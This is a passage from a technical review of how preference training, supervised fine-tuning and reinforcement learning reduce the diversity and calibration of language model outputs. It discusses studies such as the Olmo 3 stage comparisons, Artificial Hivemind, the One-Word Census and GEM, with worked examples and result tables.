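(log [π(y)/π(y′)] − log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − 1/(2β))²

Unanimous preferences move the log-ratio by exactly 1/(2β), and split preferences move it less because the votes partly cancel. The table shows the target odds in favour of the more popular of two responses with equal reference probabilities.

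| Raters who prefer it | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1⁴, or 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 | 163,000 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 | 485 million |

At the same β, IPO appears to favour majorities far less than DPO does, but much of this is a difference of scale. With β = 0.025, IPO treats near-ties the same way DPO does with β = 0.1, and it amplifies a 60% majority almost as much. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat large majorities, especially unanimous ones.

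*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO shares DPO's other weakness, because its loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair.

A simpler fix is to train as if some labels might be wrong. Label smoothing assumes a small probability ε that the rejected response is the better one, and *VPO* estimates this probability from the number of votes on each side. Both keep the difference in reward finite, but the target odds can still be very large. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, they are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

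### Choosing pairs for diversity

Someone who compares two responses doesn't see the others the model would give, so ordinary comparisons contain no direct information about variety. Developers can add this information through their choice of pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues sample many responses and divide them by a reward threshold. The winner is the most distinctive response above the threshold, and the loser is the least distinctive one below it. They apply the ordinary DPO loss to these pairs.

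This reverses typicality bias, since an unusual response wins if it is good enough. As with MARA, which equalises rewards above a threshold, the developer ignores some differences in quality to gain variety. The outcome depends on how difference is measured, and an embedding model could reward odd phrasing as easily as new ideas.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, instead train on pairs in which both responses are good. Their models are agents that act in simple games and a simulated online shop. A larger model returns to a decision point in a successful run, tries other actions and plays each one to the end. When two actions both succeed, ordinary preference labelling requires either picking a winner or leaving the pair out. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) sets a target for the ratio of the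 two actions' probabilities. The default target is the square root of the reference model's ratio, so a two-to-one preference becomes 1.41 to one. Pairs with one success and one failure keep the usual DPO loss.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. The "diverse pairs" methods adapt Lanchantin and colleagues' approach to the same data, and the tie-aware methods let DPO treat two responses as equally good.

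| Method | Success rate | Strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Diverse pairs, two versions | 0.67 and 0.69 | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, two versions | 0.65 and 0.60 | 0.31 and 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DDO did best on both measures, but its strategy count partly reflects its higher success rate. Dividing average strategies by average successes gives roughly 0.55 strategies per success before training, 0.46 after DPO and 0.53 after DDO. By this estimate, DDO preserved variety that DPO lost, but did not add any. The DDO model also recovered more often when Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful run with a different one (75% of the time, compared with 70% for the DPO model). On one of the games, a uniform target, which treats all successful actions equally, gave lower success and fewer strategies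 than the square-root target.

This experiment took its labels from task success, so it tests how to treat equally good responses, not how to correct for human taste. For open-ended writing, someone would first have to decide which responses count as equally good.

### Disagreement as taste or as error

Developers and researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) said that some tasks, such as factual questions, need consistent answers, while others, such as creative writing, benefit from diversity. For example, if a model gives the correct date of a battle 80% of the time, training that raises this to nearly 100% improves the model, even though it makes the answers less diverse.

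Amplifying the majority can also correct raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time on the comparisons they used, and that much of this may be random error. Suppose all of it is random error, with one truly better response in each pair and raters who err independently. Each rater is then right about 75% of the time, and a policy that matched their choices would give the worse response about a quarter of the time. At β = 0.1, the target gives the better response more than 99.99% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest rater error as one reason why SPL worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and fully proportional representation.

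If the same 37% came from lasting differences in taste, the target would instead discard what a quarter of people wanted. Single votes can't distinguish the two cases, but asking the same raters again could, because they would often change answers that were random errors and mostly keep those that reflected their tastes.

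## Measured loss of output diversity, stage by stage

The explanations so far imply that diversity is lost at different stages of training. If a small KL coefficient or raters' tastes cause the loss, most of it should appear during preference training. If policy gradients cause it by favouring answers that are already common, it should appear during reinforcement learning, especially without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning should narrow a model's outputs only when the fine-tuning data are narrow or scarce. Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can measure where the loss happens.

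### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran one of the first controlled tests. According to Skobelev and colleagues, RLHF with PPO reduced diversity on summarisation, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction following. This difference between tasks conflicts with a general rule that RLHF causes collapse, but the target distribution π\* allows for it, because π\* depends on how much the rewards differ and how the reference model behaves on each task.

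Other teams found the loss at different stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss on creative tasks to the reward step, and Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that diversity in storytelling dropped most steeply at DPO. Dang and colleagues, as described earlier, saw the loss during supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Each team used different models and data, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of a training method from that of the data.

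Studies of people writing with a model's help have also found a loss of diversity. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that essays co-written with InstructGPT were less varied in content, and traced the effect to the aligned model rather than to computer assistance in general. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories written with AI help more highly, but that the stories were more alike. Both studies measured diversity across writers, which a model could reduce by giving every writer similar suggestions, even if each writer saw only one.

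### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of stages. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each. Their main measure of diversity is embedding distance.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model:

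- Think learned from the reasoning traces of two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. Its developers fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, before DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

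The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The first Instruct column compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, not with the Think checkpoint it started from. RL-Zero figures are averages over the six models.

| Task | Think: fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Instruct: fine-tuning | DPO | RL | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | −7 |
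| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 0 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | −5 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | −29 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 | −1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | −5 |

Think and Instruct end up with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's, but lose it at different points. On stories, the effective number of different answers among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines. But Think's n-gram variety score on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

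The largest single loss came from a forward-KL fit, maximum likelihood training on two teachers' outputs. Such a fit is mass-covering, but the teachers' answers occupied a small part of the range of possible answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that aligned models lose diversity because RLHF uses reverse KL, and it fits the argument that the target matters more than the direction of the fit. Reinforcement learning could still be a cause, because one of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through a great deal of it. A student that imitates such a teacher can become similarly narrow during a stage with no rewards, as may have happened with text-davinci-002.

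Instruct provides a second test of this idea. It started from a checkpoint with 38% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning on broader data raised this to 62%. A forward-KL fit to a wider target should raise diversity, but a theory in which every further stage narrows the model can't explain the increase. Part of the recovery reflects worse answers, though. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4.1-mini chose the model's summaries over the reference summaries 97% of the time before this second round of fine-tuning and 20% after it. On Reddit posts, however, the rate rose from 32% to 72%.

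DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to DPO minimising a reverse KL and having small gradients when the preferred and rejected answers both lie near the model's mode. But DPO fits the choices by maximum likelihood, and at the start of training its loss gives every pair the same weight, because the policy still equals the reference model. A simpler explanation is that when the reference model produces nearly the same answer every time, the reward can shift probability between only a few alternatives.

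The averages also hide differences between tasks. On stories and contested questions, fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both lines. In Instruct, DPO caused most of the loss mainly on summaries, TruthfulQA, some mathematics and a test of predicting a program's output. How much preference training appears to matter therefore depends on whether a study uses creative prompts or summaries.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

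Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, and reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's diversity. Both results count against the claim that diversity inevitably collapses without a penalty, although the objective does permit collapse.

RL-Zero may also have kept its diversity because it differs little from the base model. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of problems correctly at the first attempt, the six RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61%, and Think answered 93%. GPT-4.1-mini rated RL-Zero's stories about as highly as the base model's.

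Two results suggest that reinforcement learning from a base model can improve answers a lot with or without a large loss of diversity. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the RL-Zero model with general rewards beat the base model in 77% of comparisons, but its diversity fell from 0.319 to 0.155, almost as low as Think's 0.146. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one of the code models went from solving 2% of problems at the first attempt to solving 67%. The structural diversity of its correct programs hardly changed (0.58, compared with 0.59 for the base model), although an embedding measure designed for code fell from 0.17 to 0.12.

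The clearest sign of the policy-gradient effect is in Instruct's last stage on GSM8K. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, but diversity among the correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. The target distribution for a verifiable reward would have kept those answers in the same proportions, so a run that reached its KL-penalised target should not have lost this diversity. The loss could come from a gradient that favours common answers, or from sampling noise that nothing counteracts. The pattern isn't general, since the same stage left Think's correct answers on GSM8K as varied as before, at about 0.05.

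### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the lost diversity, like some of the lost entropy discussed earlier, may only reflect fewer mistakes. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone, on problems with at least two correct answers.

| Task | Base: all answers | Base: correct | Think: all | Think: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct |
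|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| Format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

By these averages, diversity falls about 70% as much among Think's correct answers as among all its answers on the three mathematics sets, 95% as much on IFEval and 65% as much on MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues attribute less of the loss to real narrowing: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. They may have averaged over different models or problems. On HumanEval they attribute less than 10% of the loss to real narrowing, but the base model solved so few of those problems that there are few correct answers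 to compare.

Even the figures for correct answers aren't directly comparable. The base model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems. Karouzos and colleagues also removed Think's reasoning before measuring, whereas a base model's answer usually includes its working. Two Think answers can therefore look identical even if the reasoning behind them was different.

When a model's correct answers become less diverse, it gains less from majority voting, a common method that samples several answers and takes the most frequent final one. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and majority voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Majority voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA,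 where the most common answer is often the misconception that the question is meant to test.

Stories and contested questions have no correct answers to filter by. The base model's stories are varied, but GPT-4.1-mini preferred those of Think and Instruct 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably rambling or off-topic text. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues (2025) counted diversity only among outputs of sufficient quality. By that standard, preference-tuned models could be more diverse than both base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that base models did better on tasks that reward unpredictability. These results are compatible because someone who needs a fair random number can use any output of a base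 model, but most of its stories would have to be discarded to get ten good ones.

### Answers without reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer directly. They report that diversity didn't recover, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and not in the format of its output.

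The general claim holds for most tasks, but the paper's measurements for summaries contradict it. Diversity on GSM8K stayed at about 0.05, and on contested questions it rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. On HumanEval it fell from 0.117 to 0.060, while accuracy dropped by 32 percentage points.

| Summaries | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Preferred to reference: Think | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
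| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| One-sentence news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Switching off the reasoning brought the diversity of Reddit post summaries almost back to the base model's level. The summaries also became much worse, so the recovered diversity may come mostly from bad summaries. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the weights still contain varied good summaries.

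All these results come from one model family at one size, and mostly from a single training run of each kind. Diversity varies with the training data between the Think and Instruct lines, but the lines also have different starting points, so the data alone may not explain the difference. A direct test would train copies of the same model on data from one, two and ten teachers.

### What pretraining had already settled

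In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses already exceeded 0.7 on most prompts, and later stages raised it only modestly. The same prompts tended to produce the most uniform answers at every stage, with rank correlations between successive stages of 0.87 to 0.99. This agrees with the Olmo results for stories and contested questions.

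They then used metaphors to test whether fine-tuning creates the uniformity or reveals uniformity already present in the base model. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the five topics they planned to test. The model still used some metaphors for those topics more often than others. In later runs they added a single metaphor for each topic, and the effect depended on how common that metaphor already was in the model's responses. The most common metaphor, when added, appeared in 48% to 92% of responses, while the sixth most common appeared in 1% to 12%. The model didn't learn to use implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

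Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their data limit this claim, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to a model. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples and could easily include that much repetition.

Another experiment involved no training. Three base models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "time is". After a neutral introduction, Llama's answers varied, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

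One way to understand this is to treat a base model as a mixture. It doesn't know what kind of document it is continuing, so it averages over the possible contexts c:

π(y|x) = Σ P(c|x) · π(y|x, c)

Suppose half the documents that could follow a prompt are school essays, 90% of which call time a river, and half are comic sketches, 10% of which do. The base model outputs "river" half the time. If the opening words make clear that the document is an essay, the figure rises to 90%, although the probabilities the model assigns within essays haven't changed. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, so learning the context reduces diversity on average. Fine-tuning on assistant replies may have much the same effect permanently.

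The same mechanism could explain why chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, reduce diversity by themselves (Yun et al., 2025, *The Price of Format*). A template is strong evidence about what kind of document comes next. The experiment with empty reasoning sections didn't test this explanation, because it removed only the reasoning.

If the convergence exists before anyone collects preference data, neither typicality bias nor a small β can have created it, though both can amplify it because π\* inherits the reference model's preferences. But pretraining doesn't fully determine which answer dominates. The dominant comparison in the base model was not always dominant after fine-tuning, and Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text alone didn't predict convergence. Their fine-tuning experiments covered only five topics and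 one kind of task. Recent web text also probably includes many chatbot replies, so some of what base models trained on it associate with "Happy to help" may come from earlier aligned models.

### Current models compared with each other and with people

The best-known evidence of uniformity across models is the leading example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the 1,250 responses formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in responses from 43 of the original study's models and in new responses from 15 more recent models. A river appeared in 90% of the original responses and 81% of the new ones. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original responses, so there was one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives.

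The example is also unusually favourable to the hivemind claim, because when Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics, responses from the same model varied least when the topic was time. Across all twelve, however, responses from the 2025 and 2026 models had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the level in the original study, so on this measure the newer models are no more varied than their predecessors.

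*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts answers instead of comparing embeddings, which avoids the question of what a similarity of 0.8 means. Parikh asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories and, as a 96th prompt, to pick any word at all. Each model answered up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of those for tools. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

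Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with published norms for what people name, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. The models also tended to omit the answers that people give second most often, such as orange for a fruit. This comparison provides a human baseline, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacked, but only for one-word answers and for many models pooled together.

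Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and each additional bit means that the other models give those answers half as often. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4, the most unusual. Heavily post-trained assistants from the large companies were the most conventional, and lightly trained models or those with a built-in persona were the least conventional. Newer releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have become more conventional; for example, GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 and a version of GPT-6.1 scored 1.24. Claude also became more conventional until its fifth generation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98.

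A model can score high without varying its own answers. Claude Fable 5 gave unusual answers when asked for a cheese and a fruit, but they were gouda and mango in all eight attempts. Training could therefore make models differ more from each other while leaving each as predictable as before.

Parikh also found that, in open models from three training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the common answers, and later stages changed little. Word frequency explains little of the outcome. The models' favourite was the most frequent candidate in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 cases. Sampling from the models' answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would give the favourites an average share of 12%, but the models gave them 63%. If supervised fine-tuning revealed existing preferences, they were not simply preferences for common words.

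### Changing the fine-tuning stage

Since so much diversity disappears during supervised fine-tuning, developers could start there. One option is more and broader data. Skobelev and colleagues derive how a fit to limited data changes the collision probability. Let p be the target, q the fitted model and b the average error of q over many repetitions of the training. Then

E[Σ q²] = Σ p² + total variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b

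The variance and the squared error always add collisions, so they reduce diversity. The last term can have either sign, and it is negative if the model tends to give too little probability to the target's common answers, as it may when it starts out too random. When the average error is zero, only the variance remains, which is the sampling loss that occurs in every round of expert iteration. In ordinary fine-tuning, this loss occurs only once and shrinks as the dataset grows.

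The researchers tested the prediction on survey answers and on people's accepted solutions to programming problems. Four small instruction-tuned models wrote 32 programs per problem, which were compared in structure with the human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the models' median collision ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so two models repeated themselves too much and two repeated themselves too little. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. The human programs were all correct, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the excess variety before fine-tuning may have come from incorrect programs. Even so, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity in some models and raised it in others, as expected when models are fitted to a fixed target.

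Developers can also change the loss. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with how maximum likelihood training changes token scores. If the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the training text contains the third, a gradient step of size 1 changes their scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The step lowers the score of every alternative, including reasonable ones, so if the training text follows "I like" with "coffee", "tea" becomes less likely. When each prompt has only one recorded answer, these changes continue until that answer has all the probability.

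Their method, GEM, replaces the model's probabilities in this update with a sharpened version, proportional to π^(1/γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the changes in the example become −0.53, −0.30, +0.87 and −0.03. The update takes more from the most likely wrong token and less from the rare ones. At γ = 0, it takes only from the most likely token and stops once that is the recorded token. At γ = 1, the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

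Li and colleagues show that GEM amounts to minimising reverse KL with an entropy bonus. The bonus changes the target, so GEM preserves diversity even though reverse KL is supposedly mode-seeking. The new target for the model's own probabilities is proportional to p^γ, where p is the frequency in the data, because the update is zero on average when the sharpened probabilities equal p. With γ = 0.5, two continuations that appear in the data at a ratio of nine to one end up at three to one.

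In experiments on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM roughly matched ordinary maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on standard tasks and gave more varied outputs. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B trained with GEM scored 5 points higher on chat and 8 points higher on code than with maximum likelihood, and GEM often needed only half as many samples to match the alternatives. Fine-tuning usually causes a model to lose some earlier abilities, and GEM reduced this loss by 83%.

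### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety, and it would work as well as GEM if ordinary fine-tuning matched the data exactly. Sampling each token at a temperature of 1/γ would then give probabilities proportional to p^γ, which is GEM's target. Any advantage of GEM must therefore come from imperfect fits. Real fine-tuning sets have few answers per prompt, and maximum likelihood lowers the probability of sensible and senseless alternatives alike, so a higher temperature makes both more likely.

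After preference training, a high temperature on whole responses weakens the reward's influence, which the user may want, but it weakens the reference model's preferences equally, as with Soft Preference Learning. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 reduces the reward's influence to its level at β = 1. The true target at β = 1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.47, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.02, whereas the high temperature gives 0.27, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.11. This makes the poor response D more than twice as likely as it was before any training, and in real text the same effect would probably produce gibberish.

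Sampling temperature has a modest effect on measured diversity. For the Olmo comparison, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. Switching the base model to its developers' recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a stricter cutoff on unlikely tokens, raised its average diversity from 0.323 to 0.368, a small change compared with the 62% that Think lost in fine-tuning. However, they didn't try higher temperatures on the trained models, so their data can't show how much variety a user could regain, or how much quality would suffer. They cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that temperature can't recover what training removed and proposed changing the loss function instead. Similarly, in the earlier comparison by Slocum and colleagues, DPO at a raised temperature gave a worse trade-off between quality and diversity than their modified objective.

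Other sampling rules have not solved the problem. Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is too small relative to that of the most likely token, so that a higher temperature does less damage. When Jiang and colleagues used it, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and they concluded that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about others, especially when that sampler is min-p. A reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected found no advantage in diversity or quality over standard methods.

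Rewording the request did more, by some measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled. They didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

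## Loss of calibration

Concentrating probability on fewer answers reduces variety on open questions, and it can also make a model overconfident on questions with one right answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If training moves probability from the alternatives to the model's most likely answer, confidence rises even if that answer is right no more often than before.

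Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
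| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.13. The value depends on how researchers choose the bins, so comparisons are safest within one study.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. This model is right 68% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 68%. AUROC measures the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). It reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better.

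### Three kinds of confidence

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to each of the tokens A, B, C and D. This is exact and takes little compute, but it is not very informative when the model reasons before answering. The model has usually chosen a letter by the end of its reasoning, so it gives that letter a probability close to 1.

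Agreement between samples can also measure a model's confidence on open questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 responses to each question, group those that give the same answer in different words, and take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

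The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt the model to state it. The stated confidence is part of the text of a response, and nothing forces it to match the token probabilities or the agreement among sampled responses. Those two measures come directly from the policy, so the formula for the target distribution π\* applies to them.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y) over real text. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer a is correct 60% of the time and answer b 40%. The expected loss is

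−0.6 log π(a) − 0.4 log π(b)

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the two answers their true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss rises to 1.06 if the model gives them probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities.

A real model may not reach the minimum loss, but it can be calibrated without doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that if a model gives its likelier answers too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss. Any model flexible enough to learn this rescaling should therefore end up close to calibrated, at least on this coarse measure.

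Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. A model that is 70% confident in its most likely answer but only 60% accurate could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that answer slightly less likely. To do this from the first word, it must estimate internally which answer it will give. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and they tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

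Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

Reasoning disturbed calibration even without preference training. The theory predicts this because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but a much smaller share of their samples gave that answer. In such a case, sharpening would improve calibration by concentrating probability on the most common answer.

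### A reward for being right

Now suppose that preference training or reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Start from a calibrated reference model, so that π_ref(a) equals the probability p(a) that a is correct. On a single question with a known answer, the reward would simply teach the model that answer. But across a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and the average reward for answering a is p(a). Putting this into the formula for the target gives

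π\*(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(p(a)/β)

This derivation is our own, but it only applies the general formula to uncertain answers. The table shows the result for questions with two possible answers. The first column gives the model's original confidence in its top answer, which is also the share of questions on which that answer is right. The last column comes from sampling the β = 0.1 target at a temperature of 5.

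| Original confidence | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 92% | 62% |
| 80% | 88% | 99.94% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9999% | 95% |

At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split between two answers becomes about 92/8, although the likelier answer is still correct only 60% of the time. The policy earns more reward because it gives the likelier answer more often, which raises the accuracy of a single sample from 52% to 58%. Rewarding correctness therefore trains the model to concentrate on the likelier answer, so the frequency of its answers no longer reflects its uncertainty.

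Filtered imitation has the same effect. If a developer keeps only correct answers from this group of questions and refits the model exactly, one round turns a 60/40 split between two competing guesses into 69/31, and ten rounds turn it into 99/1. The split changes because the guesses pass the filter at different rates, whereas two phrasings of a correct answer would pass at the same rate and keep their ratio.

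*SanSi* (2026) points out that the optimal confidence without a KL penalty is 100%, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also expects models trained on such rewards to be overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a proof that any optimal policy without entropy regularisation puts all its probability on a single correct response, but this holds only if there is just one correct response. The weaker conclusion, that wrong answers get no probability in training, is enough to cause overconfidence on new questions that look similar.

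For RLHF, the derivation gives the direction of the effect better than its size, because human raters reward many things besides correctness.

### Repair by temperature

OpenAI published the best-known evidence in 2023. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, matched its accuracy closely before post-training but much less closely afterwards.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if they could see the lettered options, and larger models were better calibrated. Models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement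 learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

A single temperature can restore calibration only because training kept the order of the model's beliefs and roughly kept their spacing. Temperature divides all the differences in log-probability by the same number, so it couldn't correct a change in order or a large change in relative spacing. The target distribution also preserves the order and approximate spacing. In the table above, a temperature of 5 brings every row back to within four percentage points of the original. The correction is approximate because the temperature needed depends on the belief. At β = 0.1, beliefs near 50/50 need a temperature of 6 and a 99% belief needs about 3.

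A single temperature can't restore differences between answers that all have the same confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Any rescaling would give all of a model's answers in this group the same new confidence. Setting it to their average accuracy would lower the ECE but wouldn't separate the safe answers from the doubtful ones.

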